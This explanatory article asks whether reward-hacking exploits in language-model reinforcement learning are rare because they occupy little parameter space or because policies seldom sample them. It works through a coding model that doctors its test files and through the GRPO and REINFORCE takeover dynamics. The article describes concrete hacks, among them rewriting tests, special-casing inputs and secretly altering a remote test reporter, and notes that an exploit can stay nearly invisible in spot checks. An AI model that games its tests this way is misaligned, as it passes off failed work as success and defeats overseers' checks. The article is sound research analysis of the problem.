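# Parameter-space volume and exploration probability: which limits how often trained systems find extreme exploits?

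## What are the two quantities, and what does each claim to explain?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers have long used the method for game-playing programs and robots. They now also use it on large language models that have already learned to predict text, training them further on tasks such as writing software. The reward is nearly always a stand-in for what the engineers want. A system can sometimes earn it without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

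Some reward hacks are small shortcuts, while others would be long, strange courses of action that no engineer had in mind. Writers often conflate two explanations of why the strange ones might be rare. The first is that the parameter settings that produce such a hack make up too small a share of all possible settings. The second is that the system never tries the hack during training, so training has nothing to reinforce.

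### A coding model and its tests

Suppose a company trains a language model to repair faulty programs. Each task consists of a folder of code with a broken function in it, a description of the fault and a file of tests. The model reads files, runs commands and edits code until it stops. The company's software then runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if all pass and 0 if any fail. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

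The model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. One complete setting of them, θ, is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Each θ fixes a policy, the rule that gives every possible next word or command a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the words and commands chosen during an attempt gives π(τ | θ), the probability of the whole attempt, or rollout, τ. Training changes θ, and a checkpoint is the value of θ at one moment in training.

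The model can earn a reward of 1 by repairing the function or by rewriting the test file so that the tests pass whatever the function does. Rewriting the tests is an exploit, meaning an output or course of action that earns high reward through a flaw in the reward, without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of cheating by coding models, lists modifying or deleting tests among the known hacks, along with special-casing the test inputs and exiting early with a success status. Training reinforces an exploit just as it would reinforce a real solution, since the reward is 1 either way.

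The example is close to real experiments. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), the experimenters gave an agent a function signature in one file and tests in another, told it not to modify the tests, and asked it to write the function so that they passed. Some of the test files demanded two different outputs for the same input. No legitimate function can pass those tests, so the agent could get full reward only by hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, separates shortcuts that the environment makes available, such as visible tests or a test harness that the agent can modify, from behaviour that depends on the policy. A writable test file is available from the start of training, but how often the model uses it depends on the model.

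Rewriting a test file may take a single edit, but an extreme exploit is much further from ordinary behaviour. Suppose the tests run on another machine, and the model can fake a pass only by working out which program reports the results, getting permission to change it, and altering its output while leaving the visible files in order. Each step is unlikely for a model that sets out to fix a bug, and the starting policy almost never produces the whole sequence.

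### Edge instantiation and the reply to it

The argument for expecting extreme exploits predates coding models. *Edge instantiation*, a page Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the online encyclopaedia Arbital and last edited in 2016, hypothesises that for most goals one might formalise, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the solution space and looks weird to the person who set the goal. One example is a machine meant to make humans smile. If its score counts smiling faces, the optimum is a universe full of microscopic smiley faces, because smaller faces allow a higher count. Yudkowsky attributes this to a general tendency, which he credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing, rather than to an unlucky reading of an ambiguous word. Maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features that the score leaves out to extreme values.

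Capping the score does not obviously help. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine gets 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Building helpers that keep filling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down, raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, so overfilling it still has a higher expected score than stopping at four buckets. The coding reward has the same form. If an honest repair fails on some odd test one time in a hundred and a doctored test file never fails, the policy with the highest average reward is one that always doctors the file.

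The usual reply is that all this describes the maximum, which gradient training does not find. Training starts from one θ, takes small steps in whichever direction raises the measured score, and ends at a θ that scores well. It may never reach a better-scoring θ far away. This reply is sound for training, but it does not cover a trained model that itself searches through plans for the best-scoring one, and Yudkowsky explicitly says the pressure towards extremes can enter at any stage that ranks solutions. The reply also does not explain what keeps training away from the exploit, and its defenders need one of two quite different explanations.

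### The volume reply: too little room

According to the volume reply, policies that exploit fill too little of parameter space for training to find them. A policy counts as exploiting here if it produces the exploit in at least half of its rollouts. The volume reply comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples and does not have to generate its own training data.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) describe what they call the volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the relative volumes of regions in parameter space are the main factor, apart from the loss (the error that training reduces), that determines which network gradient descent produces. In its strongest form, training draws parameters θ with probability proportional to ρ(θ) · exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is a density over parameters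 that engineers fix before training and L is the loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this form is probably false of real networks. They prefer a weaker version that compares only whole catchment areas, where a catchment area is all of the parameter space that flows towards one low-loss region. In this version, the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the probability that ρ assigns to its catchment area.

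Some measure of this kind seems necessary, because cruder ways of counting fail badly. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay against predicting an AI's goals by counting the possibilities, gives the example of a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Practically none of the functions that fit those 992 examples gets even half of the other sums right, yet trained networks do generalise. The essay also describes image classifiers that Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately spoiled by adding a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. The spoiled networks were nearly perfect on the training set but no better than chance on the test set, and they usually lay close in parameter space to the networks that ordinary training finds. In the essay's illustration, ordinary training passed many of them and reached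 98.5% test accuracy.

Applied to the coding model, the volume reply is that parameter settings which doctor the tests exist, perhaps quite near the path of training, but training misses them because they are so few. This is weaker than it looks, because Goldstein's spoiled classifiers did no better on the training data than the good ones, so nothing in the ordinary loss pulled training towards them. An exploit, however, receives at least as much reward as an honest repair, and under the strong hypothesis (with reward in place of negative loss) a large enough advantage in reward makes up for a small volume. The reply also needs separate evidence that training picks out regions by their volume. It infers that exploits are unlikely because they are few, which is the reverse of the inference the essay attacks, from "there are more networks of this kind" to "training will probably produce one".

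For exploits, the idea mostly appears as an intuition about sharpness. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, which proposes a change to how engineers train language models on a learned reward, starts from the intuition that an agent with a reward-hacking policy has entered a sharp region, where it scores far above similar policies. But this region is in policy space, where policies are "similar" if they give similar probabilities to the same outputs. A small step in the parameters can change those probabilities a great deal or hardly at all, so a sharp region of policy space need not be a small region of parameter space.

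### The exploration reply: nothing to reinforce

The exploration reply is that training cannot reinforce what the policy never samples. It makes no claim about how much of parameter space exploits occupy. Alex Turner's 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target* is an early statement of this reply. A later forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, summarises Turner's thesis as saying that reward becomes what a system optimises only under premises too narrow to cover future, more powerful systems.

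One of those premises concerns exploration. Convergence theorems guarantee that certain algorithms reach the optimal policy, provided they cover all the options. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each situation is and passes the value of a large reward back to every situation from which the agent can reach it. If an extremely rewarding drug lay on the other side of the world, an agent following the finished table would cross the world to take it. But a real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. Practical agents will not explore that way, so the theorems do not apply to them, and they will not necessarily explore tampering with their own reward.

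The conclusion of that argument is that a trained system will not, by default, come to value reward for its own sake. The reply to edge instantiation uses only the step about sampling, so it can stand even if this conclusion about motives is wrong. The argument's scope is disputed. The forum question records an objection by the pseudonymous writer gwern, who holds that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The starting point also matters. A policy that starts as random noise has no tendency to look for the test file, but a language model trained on a lot of text about software, tests and cheating may have some such tendency before it receives its first reward.

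### Definitions

Let E be the set of rollouts that contain the exploit. The exploration probability of a checkpoint θ is the chance that one rollout from its policy contains the exploit:

p(θ) = Σ π(τ | θ), with the sum running over all τ in E.

If the coding model doctors the tests in 3 of every 1,000 attempts, p(θ) is 0.003. The volume share needs a further ingredient, a probability distribution μ over parameter settings. It is the fraction of parameter space, as μ weighs it, that holds exploiting policies:

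v = μ({θ : p(θ) ≥ ½}).

In words, v is the chance that a random draw from μ yields a model that doctors the tests at least half the time.

p is a property of a single checkpoint on a given set of tasks, and it can change with every update. Training does not alter the share v, which depends on the model's architecture, the exploit, the tasks and μ. Choosing a different distribution μ gives a different share for the same exploit. One natural μ is the distribution from which engineers draw a network's random starting parameters. Another is a narrow bell curve around a model that has already learned to predict text. Plain geometric volume, which needs no μ, is not a safe substitute, because Scherlis and Belrose found regions where it is infinite. In their handwritten-digit data, some pixels are never used, so the parameters attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting behaviour.

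A tiny v means little on its own. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw from the starting distribution of the language model Pythia 31M has about a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of producing the trained model or one that behaves nearly the same. Training still reached that model. The estimate covers the surroundings of one network, not competent language models in general, but it shows that the volume reply has to rest on a comparison between the exploit's region and the regions of rival policies that earn similar reward.

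### Why it matters which reply is right

Suppose the company collects more rollouts from its starting checkpoint, which produces the exploit with probability p = one in a million on each attempt. The chance that n rollouts include at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10,000 rollouts and about 63% for a million. On the exploration reply, a bigger training run is therefore riskier. On the volume reply, there is no comparable reason for exploits to become more common, because the extra rollouts leave parameter space unchanged and mainly give a less noisy estimate of which way to move θ.

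If the company replaces the starting model with one of the same architecture that was trained on many accounts of people gaming test suites, the exploration probability may be a thousand times higher. The volume share under the random starting distribution is exactly the same, so anyone who relies on it should expect the two models to end up exploiting about equally often. A defender of the volume reply can avoid this prediction by centring μ on the starting model, but must then state that choice before seeing the results.

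Changing the optimiser is a less clean test. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* reports less reward hacking from evolution strategies, which perturb the parameters at random, score each perturbed policy and move towards the better ones. In the discussion under *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post on the method, one participant offers a volume explanation, suggesting that the method ends up in wider basins, connected regions of parameter space in which the reward stays close to its value at a local optimum. Another doubts that reward hacks are more brittle than other strategies in general, arguing that they are not a natural category for either the model or the reward function. But the method also changes how training finds candidate behaviours, so exploration could also explain the result. A sharper comparison would keep the sampling of rollouts fixed and change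 only the optimiser's preference for wide basins. The volume explanation predicts that a stronger preference would lead to fewer exploits, while the exploration explanation predicts little difference, at least until the two policies have drifted far enough apart to sample different behaviours.

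## How is an exploit's share of parameter space measured?

One could measure the share v by drawing parameter settings from μ, running each resulting policy on the tasks, and counting the ones that exploit. This works only if exploiting policies are fairly common. If a thousand draws turn up none, v is probably below 0.3%, but it could be one in a million or one in 10 to the power of a million. Scherlis and Belrose mention an optimiser called Guess & Check, which samples this way until a network's training loss falls below a threshold, but the experiments with it covered only very simple tasks. The method would be hopeless for a language model drawn from its random starting distribution, because practically every draw writes gibberish and so can't produce the commands needed to tamper with a test file.

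Researchers therefore often start from a single network that already has the behaviour. They choose a loss function that is lowest at that network, usually the training loss, and measure the volume V(ε) of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher. For the coding model, a natural loss would be 1 − p(θ), the probability that a rollout leaves the tests alone. A model that always tampers with the tests then has a loss of 0, and the exploiting policies are those with a loss of at most ½.

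### Curvature and the rescaling objection

A common way to approximate V(ε) is to use the curvature of the loss at a minimum. The slope there is zero, so the shape nearby depends on the second derivatives, which form a matrix H called the Hessian. A small change δ in the parameters raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ. Suppose the model has d parameters and H has positive eigenvalues h₁, ..., h_d, which are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. The region within the tolerance is then an ellipsoid that extends √(2ε/hᵢ) from the minimum along direction i. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) / √(h₁h₂···h_d), so it is smaller around a sharp minimum, where the curvatures are large, than around a flat one. In practice, researchers often reduce the eigenvalues to a single number, such as the largest one or their sum.

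Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that this number can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. They considered networks of rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If an engineer multiplies all the weights going into a layer by 10 and divides all the weights coming out by 10, the two changes cancel, and the network gives the same output for every input. But it is now at a different point in parameter space, with different curvatures.

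The smallest case has one unit, with an incoming weight w₁ and an outgoing weight w₂, trained on one example with input 1 and correct output 1. For positive w₁ the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)², and every setting with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum. The largest curvature at such a minimum is 2(w₁² + w₂²). It is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), which computes the same function. Rescaling by a larger factor can make the curvature arbitrarily large. So if a company found the model that doctors tests at a sharp minimum and the honest model at a flat one, it could reverse the ranking by rescaling the honest model's weights without changing its outputs.

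Plain volume also fails to rank an exploit against an honest solution, because both can have infinite volume. In the same example, the settings within the tolerance form a ribbon along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Its width at each w₁ is 2√ε/w₁, which shrinks so slowly that the ribbon's total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that in networks with one layer of rectified units, the connected region around every minimum has infinite volume at every tolerance, as long as neither weight matrix is zero.

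This objection does not apply to the share v, because v counts all the rescaled copies of an exploiting policy and μ keeps the total finite. However, v depends on the choice of μ. If μ is a standard normal distribution in each weight, its density at (1, 1) is about 10²¹ times its density at (10, 0.1), although the two settings behave identically. Rescaling can also still affect an estimate made around a single network. Researchers have looked for measures of flatness that such symmetries do not change, from *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) to *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026).

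### The local learning coefficient

The curvature formula has another weakness. It assumes that the loss rises in every direction, while large networks usually have directions in which the parameters can move without any effect, and a single zero eigenvalue makes the formula blow up. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, deal with this by adapting a law that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe found for such degenerate models. As the tolerance ε goes to zero, the volume around a minimum follows

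V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. When the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives the same power of ε as the curvature formula. Degenerate minima have smaller coefficients. When m is 1, halving an already small tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying the parameters to the finer tolerance takes about λ more bits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that when a minimum has a small λ, more of the nearby settings reach a similarly low loss.

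Two losses in two parameters show the difference. For w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. For (w₁w₂)², the loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| is below √ε. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, those settings form a cross along the two axes. In the quarter where both weights are positive, the strip with w₁ below √ε has area √ε, because w₂ can take any value there. The rest of that quarter adds the integral of √ε/w₁ from √ε to 1. The four quarters have a total area of 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2. The table gives both areas as shares of the square.

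| Tolerance ε | Share for w₁² + w₂² | Share for (w₁w₂)² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% | 710 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% | 10,000 |

The cross-shaped basin has the larger volume, and its relative advantage grows as the tolerance shrinks. Every entry of the Hessian at the centre of the cross is zero, which shows that the basin is flat there but not how much volume it has. The Hessian is also zero at the centre for w₁²w₂⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues, where λ is only ¼ and the volume is larger still.

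The rescaling objection does not apply to the coefficient λ. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables near the minimum alters λ, and rescaling a layer is such a change. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) writes the law with a density over parameters inside the integral, so that V(ε) is a probability under μ. As long as that density is smooth and positive near the minimum, it affects c but not λ.

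The drawback of this robustness is that λ leaves out c, which can matter more than λ at any tolerance of practical interest. Multiplying the second loss by a million leaves its λ at ½, but at a tolerance of 0.01 its basin is now about one-eighth the size of the disc, and it becomes larger than the disc only at much finer tolerances. This is a serious limitation for exploits because, with the loss 1 − p(θ), the boundary of the exploiting region lies at a tolerance of ½, far from the limit that defines λ. Two exploits with the same λ could have enormously different volume shares, and an exploit with a lower λ could have a smaller share than one with a higher λ.

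Estimating λ also involves choices. Lau and colleagues take a random walk through the parameters near the trained network, using noisy gradient steps and a pull back towards the starting point, and average how much the loss rises along the way. A small rise means a small λ. They report that the estimator is accurate on simplified networks of up to 100 million parameters, whose true λ is known from theory. But the experimenter has to set the strength of the pull. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which uses the estimator to follow small models through training, sets it so that the walk covers the whole basin without entering neighbouring ones. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the theory requires a similar choice, the radius of the neighbourhood. Neither choice is obvious when the extent of the exploit's basin is unknown.

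### Estimating the volume of a trained network directly

Scherlis and Belrose estimate V(ε) itself, including the constant. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the perturbed network's output probabilities have moved from the original's. It is zero when the two agree, and they usually set the tolerance at 0.01 nats, a very small difference. Because the trained network's divergence from itself is always zero, the network does not have to be at a minimum of the training loss, so the method suits a checkpoint taken partway through reinforcement learning.

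The procedure picks random directions in parameter space and searches along each one for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the tolerance. Each direction contributes to the raw volume in proportion to r raised to the number of parameters, and the estimate averages these contributions. To keep the result finite, Scherlis and Belrose weight the space by the bell curve from which engineers draw the starting parameters. With this method, they estimated a share of one in 10 to the power of 360 million for Pythia 31M, or nearly twelve factors of ten for each of its 31 million parameters.

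That figure is probably too small. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes more than 10^130,000 times as much raw volume. A few very long directions hold nearly all of the volume, and random sampling almost never hits them. Scherlis and Belrose compare the problem to measuring a needle or a pancake along randomly chosen lines. Large overestimates are extremely unlikely, because the chance of overshooting by a factor of 10^k is at most one in 10^k. The result is effectively a lower bound, so when two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is the better one.

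To reduce the bias, they tilt the sampling towards directions that look flat, using statistics that the Adam optimiser already collects during training. This clearly raised the estimates. On a small network of 4,810 parameters, tilting by the full Hessian of the divergence made almost no difference, while using only its diagonal helped a lot, and they do not know why. They also say it is unclear how close even the improved estimates are to the true values. An exploit's region could therefore look smaller than an honest solution's merely because its long directions are harder to find.

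Other choices push the figure down further. The method counts only settings that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the region, so it misses the rest of the region and all equivalent networks elsewhere. It also requires nearly the same behaviour on every input, whereas policies that share an exploit can differ in all other respects. For Pythia, the inputs were 20 passages of ordinary text, which might never reveal a habit of editing test files.

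Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers of 3.4 million parameters each, one normally and one spoiled in the same way as Goldstein's. The spoiled network had the smaller volume at the end of training, even when they measured it on training images where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. For much of training, however, it had the larger volume, and it fell below the normal network only after about 30,000 steps, so the ranking depended on the checkpoint. They hope volume estimates can eventually help detect backdoors or scheming, but they did not test this.

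### Random perturbations of pretrained language models

When reinforcement learning will only adjust a pretrained model, the other choice of μ, a narrow bell curve around the pretrained parameters, is more suitable and makes brute-force counting practical again. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) add random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and define the solution density as the chance that the noisy model scores at least m higher than the original on a task. This has the same form as v, with "scores at least m higher" in place of "exploits at least half the time".

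They drew 1,000 perturbations for each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight. They then scored the perturbed models on three mathematical reasoning tasks. Solution density rose steadily with model size for several values of the margin. Among 500 perturbations, the share that matched or beat the original model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

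The 60% figures are less striking than they look because they count ties and tiny gains. Noise that only flipped a few borderline answers at random would match or beat the original about half of the time. The shares with larger gains, such as five percentage points, are better evidence of useful settings nearby, and they also grew with model size. However, the same noise per weight can disturb some models more than others. The largest model has 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the noise moves it eight times as far in parameter space, yet it may tolerate the noise much better. The trend with size therefore reflects both the density of good settings and the models' robustness to noise.

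Pretraining seems to make good parameter settings more common near a network's current weights. In a toy experiment, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue several kinds of curves. None of a thousand perturbations of an untrained network continued a test line well, but some perturbations of the pretrained network did. Good settings also tend to be specialized. Across 500 perturbations and seven tasks, those that most improved performance on one task often worsened it on others.

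A model's score can rise just because its answers are better formatted. Gan and Isola tested 3,000 perturbations of a 3-billion-parameter model, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to each GSM8K problem by vote. This reached 86.7% accuracy, of which 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but written in a format the checker rejected, and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong. Solution density counts any perturbation that raises the score, so it would count exploits too. But a checker that compares a final number with the right answer leaves little to exploit, so these results are best read as densities of skills and formatting habits.

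*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that a pretrained model already has most of the abilities that later training seems to add, and that training mainly switches them on. The evidence is an adapter that adds one vector per layer to the model's internal state, the same for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, it reached an average accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method with far more trainable parameters, and 0.620 without adaptation. On this view, a random perturbation improves performance on a task when it moves the model's internal state into the region that switches the relevant ability on.

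To test this, Gröger and colleagues repeated the random search on all 18 models, with 300 perturbations at each of several noise levels. They set the levels separately for each model, based on how far the noise moved its internal state, which partly addresses the concern about comparing models of different sizes. They scored every perturbed model on 32 items, kept the best 20, and scored those again on 64 new items. They counted a perturbed model as an expert if it still wrote fluently and scored at least 0.10 higher than the original on the new items.

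On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the retested models passed, with 87% for two of the Qwen models and at most 3% for ten of the 18. The average was 1.3% on nine other behaviours, including answering in French, talking like a pirate, copying the input and applying a letter cipher. These percentages are shares of the best 20 out of 300 draws, so they are not densities. On GSM8K, 20% of 20 is four confirmed experts, which would put the density at 1.3% or somewhat more. The same arithmetic gives slightly under one in a thousand for the nine behaviours.

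Gröger and colleagues also measured the size of the region in which each behaviour's gain persists, by lengthening, shortening and rotating the trained vectors and recording where at least half of the gain survived. Random search found no experts for the quarter of model and behaviour pairs with the narrowest regions, but found some for 17% of the quarter with the widest. This supports the idea that region size governs what random search finds. A result on GSM8K fits this idea less well. The experts there moved the model's internal state at a typical angle of about 77 degrees to the trained direction, whereas on the nine behaviours a rotation of about 50 degrees was enough to remove half of the gain. Some experts may be reaching higher scores through a different mechanism from the trained vectors.

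Answering in French, talking like a pirate and playing a grumpy critic had the narrowest regions, and the search found no expert for any of them in any model. Training for 200 steps on 400 examples still produced all three to some degree, so a behaviour can be too rare for hundreds of random draws to find but easy to teach by example. Doctoring a test file is more like these behaviours than like better arithmetic, so the GSM8K figures are a poor guide to how common such doctoring is around a pretrained model.

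Neither Gan and Isola nor Gröger and colleagues counted exploits, and neither Scherlis and Belrose nor Lau and colleagues measured the volume around an exploiting policy, so none of this work gives a volume share for even the simplest exploit. Measuring the share for the doctored test file would take fairly little compute. An experimenter could perturb a pretrained coding model a thousand times, give each version 20 tasks with a writable test file, and count the versions that rewrite the file in at least ten tasks. For an extreme exploit, the same count would almost certainly be zero. The experimenter would instead have to train a model to carry out the whole sequence, perhaps by showing it examples, and then estimate the volume around that model, which would give only a lower bound on the exploit's share.

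## How does sampling probability decide what a policy gradient can reinforce?

Training has to reach the exploiting settings, wherever they lie in parameter space, through updates computed from sampled rollouts. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a policy gradient, a rule that raises the probability of sampled outputs that scored above average and lowers that of the rest. The basic version, REINFORCE, samples a rollout τ and finds ∇log π(τ | θ), the direction in parameter space that most increases the rollout's log-probability. It then moves the parameters θ in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. These moves, averaged over many samples, follow the slope of the expected reward. But a rollout the policy doesn't sample contributes nothing, and the slope itself is nearly zero when the exploit is rare.

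### The update for two outcomes

Suppose the coding model has two options on a task. It doctors the tests with probability p or attempts an honest repair with probability 1 − p, and a single parameter controls the choice, the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A small increase in z raises p at the rate p(1 − p). If doctoring earns Δ more on average than an honest attempt, the expected reward is a constant plus Δp, and its slope in z is Δp(1 − p). With step size η, and with t counting updates, training moves z at the rate

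dz/dt = ηΔp(1 − p).

Converting this change in z into a change in p brings in the factor p(1 − p) a second time:

dp/dt = ηΔp²(1 − p)².

One factor of p reflects how often the policy samples the exploit. The other is there because a given change in log-odds moves a small probability by only a small amount. Integrating from a starting probability p₀ up to one half gives the takeover time

T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (ηΔ),

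which is close to 1/(ηΔp₀) when p₀ is small. An exploit that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to take over.

The first doubling of p takes half of that time. With ηΔ = 1 and p₀ = 10⁻⁴, takeover takes about 10,000 updates, and the exploit appears in less than 1% of rollouts until the last 108 updates. An engineer who checks a few dozen rollouts now and then would probably see nothing wrong for almost the whole run.

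### Dividing by the standard deviation

Many engineers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for each task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The update uses this result, called the advantage, in place of the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) shows that when the reward is 0 or 1 and the probability of success is p, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. If doctoring the tests is the only way to succeed and p is 10⁻⁴, each doctored rollout gets an advantage of about 100.

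With two outcomes, the standard deviation of the reward is Δ√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the earlier slope by it gives dz/dt = η√(p(1 − p)), and therefore

dp/dt = η(p(1 − p))^1.5.

The takeover time is now 2(1 − 2p₀) / (η√(p₀(1 − p₀))), or about 2/(η√p₀) when p₀ is small. An exploit that starts out a hundred times rarer therefore takes only ten times as long to take over. The time also no longer depends on the reward gap Δ. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the same result for a choice between two answers, where only the sign of the reward difference matters after normalisation. Training would then reinforce an exploit equally fast whether it scores slightly better or far better than honest work.

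Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, place both rules in a wider family of methods that perform gradient ascent on a function of the success probability p. When the reward is 0 or 1, that function is p for REINFORCE and approximately 2 arcsin √p for GRPO. It is log p for a third method, which samples until it has B successes and trains only on those. In the two-outcome model, this third method needs only about ln(1/p₀) updates, but the first update alone takes about B/p₀ rollouts, and the total number of rollouts over the run is again proportional to 1/p₀.

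GRPO's speedup over REINFORCE also shrinks for the rarest exploits, which matter most here. The square-root law assumes that GRPO divides by the true standard deviation of the reward, but in practice GRPO estimates it from a group of G rollouts. A single success in the group has an advantage of √(G − 1), however rare successes are. When p is well below 1/G, the update becomes dp/dt ≈ η√(G − 1)p², and the takeover time is about 1/(η√(G − 1)p₀). *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) likewise finds that the arcsine description breaks down near both ends of the probability range, over a region that narrows as the group grows. The table shows the number of updates to takeover, with η and Δ set to 1.

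| Starting probability | REINFORCE | GRPO, true standard deviation | GRPO, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 200 | 2,600 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 2,000 | 260,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 63,000 | 260 million |

The square-root law also requires all ordinary rollouts to earn the same reward. If honest repairs pass 60% of the time, the reward's standard deviation is about 0.49 even when the model never cheats. Dividing by it only roughly doubles the update, so the takeover time again grows as 1/p₀. Normalisation therefore speeds up an exploit most on tasks where honest attempts always fail, such as those with contradictory tests.

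These times come from a model with one parameter and exact averages. A real network shares its parameters among all outputs, so updates on other rollouts can also change p, and takeover times in real training runs may differ from these.

### Steps without a hit

Each training step samples a finite number of rollouts, so many steps may contain no exploit. With N = 1,024 rollouts a step and p = 10⁻⁴, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives at least one exploit in about 10% of steps. With p = 10⁻⁹, an exploit appears in about one step in a million, and a run of 10,000 steps has a 1% chance of producing one. Most such runs would therefore get no growth in p from the exploit's reward, even though the averaged equations describe slow, steady growth.

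If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so all the advantages are zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes no gradient to GRPO, leaving only the effect of any separate penalty in the objective. A group is informative when it contains at least one success and one failure. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts is informative with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For p = 10⁻⁴ and groups of 16, that is 0.16%. When some honest attempts in a group pass and others fail, the group produces an update even without the exploit, but that update contains no information about what the exploit would have earned.

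*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small, even if the policy's reward is far from the best possible. Sampling more rollouts reduces the noise in the gradient estimate but does not make the expected gradient larger. The Adam optimiser does not fix this either, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, in which inputs with more varied rewards still outweigh the others.

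Engineers have tried to waste fewer rollouts on groups with equal rewards. One method, dynamic sampling, draws extra tasks and discards those on which all rollouts scored the same. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the model still generates all the discarded rollouts. Dynamic sampling doesn't make a rare exploit more likely on a given task, but it could still favour exploits. If the model fails a task whenever it tries honestly but occasionally passes by cheating, the filter keeps that task when a rollout cheats and discards it otherwise. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another method, which builds advantages from how uncertain the model was at each word, so that even equal rewards give an update. That update can't favour an exploit for its reward, because the reward function has not yet scored one.

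### When training makes the exploit rarer

In the two-outcome model, p can only rise, but with a third outcome it can fall even when the exploit has the highest reward. Suppose a failed repair earns 0, a good repair 0.9 and a doctored test file 1, and the policy currently produces them with probabilities 0.39, 0.60 and 0.01. The average reward is 0.55. If each outcome y has its own parameter and the policy is proportional to the exponential of these parameters, REINFORCE changes each parameter at a rate of ηπ(y)(r(y) − 0.55). The exploit's parameter rises at a rate of 0.0045η. The good repair's rises at 0.21η, despite its lower reward, because the policy samples it 60 times as often. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the exploit's probability shrinks by about 3.8% per unit of ηt.

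This crowding out can last a very long time. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call it coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, and construct an example with a single prompt. The base model, from which training starts, needs at most six tries on average to produce the best response. Under REINFORCE, the average reward rises throughout, but the best response's probability first falls to a value exponentially small in 1/√ε, where ε is how close to the maximum reward the policy must eventually get. Training then needs exponentially many steps to recover. The collapse happens even with exact gradients, so more rollouts would not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent it either.

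The result describes a worst case. Huang and colleagues had correct answers in mind, but their theory defines the best response purely by its reward, so it applies equally to exploits. A model that learns good honest repairs early may become less likely to find an exploit with a slightly higher reward. They propose keeping a strong penalty but repeatedly resetting its reference point to the latest policy, which would protect rare exploits as well as rare correct answers.

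### The optimum under a penalty

Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The objective becomes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can take any form, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

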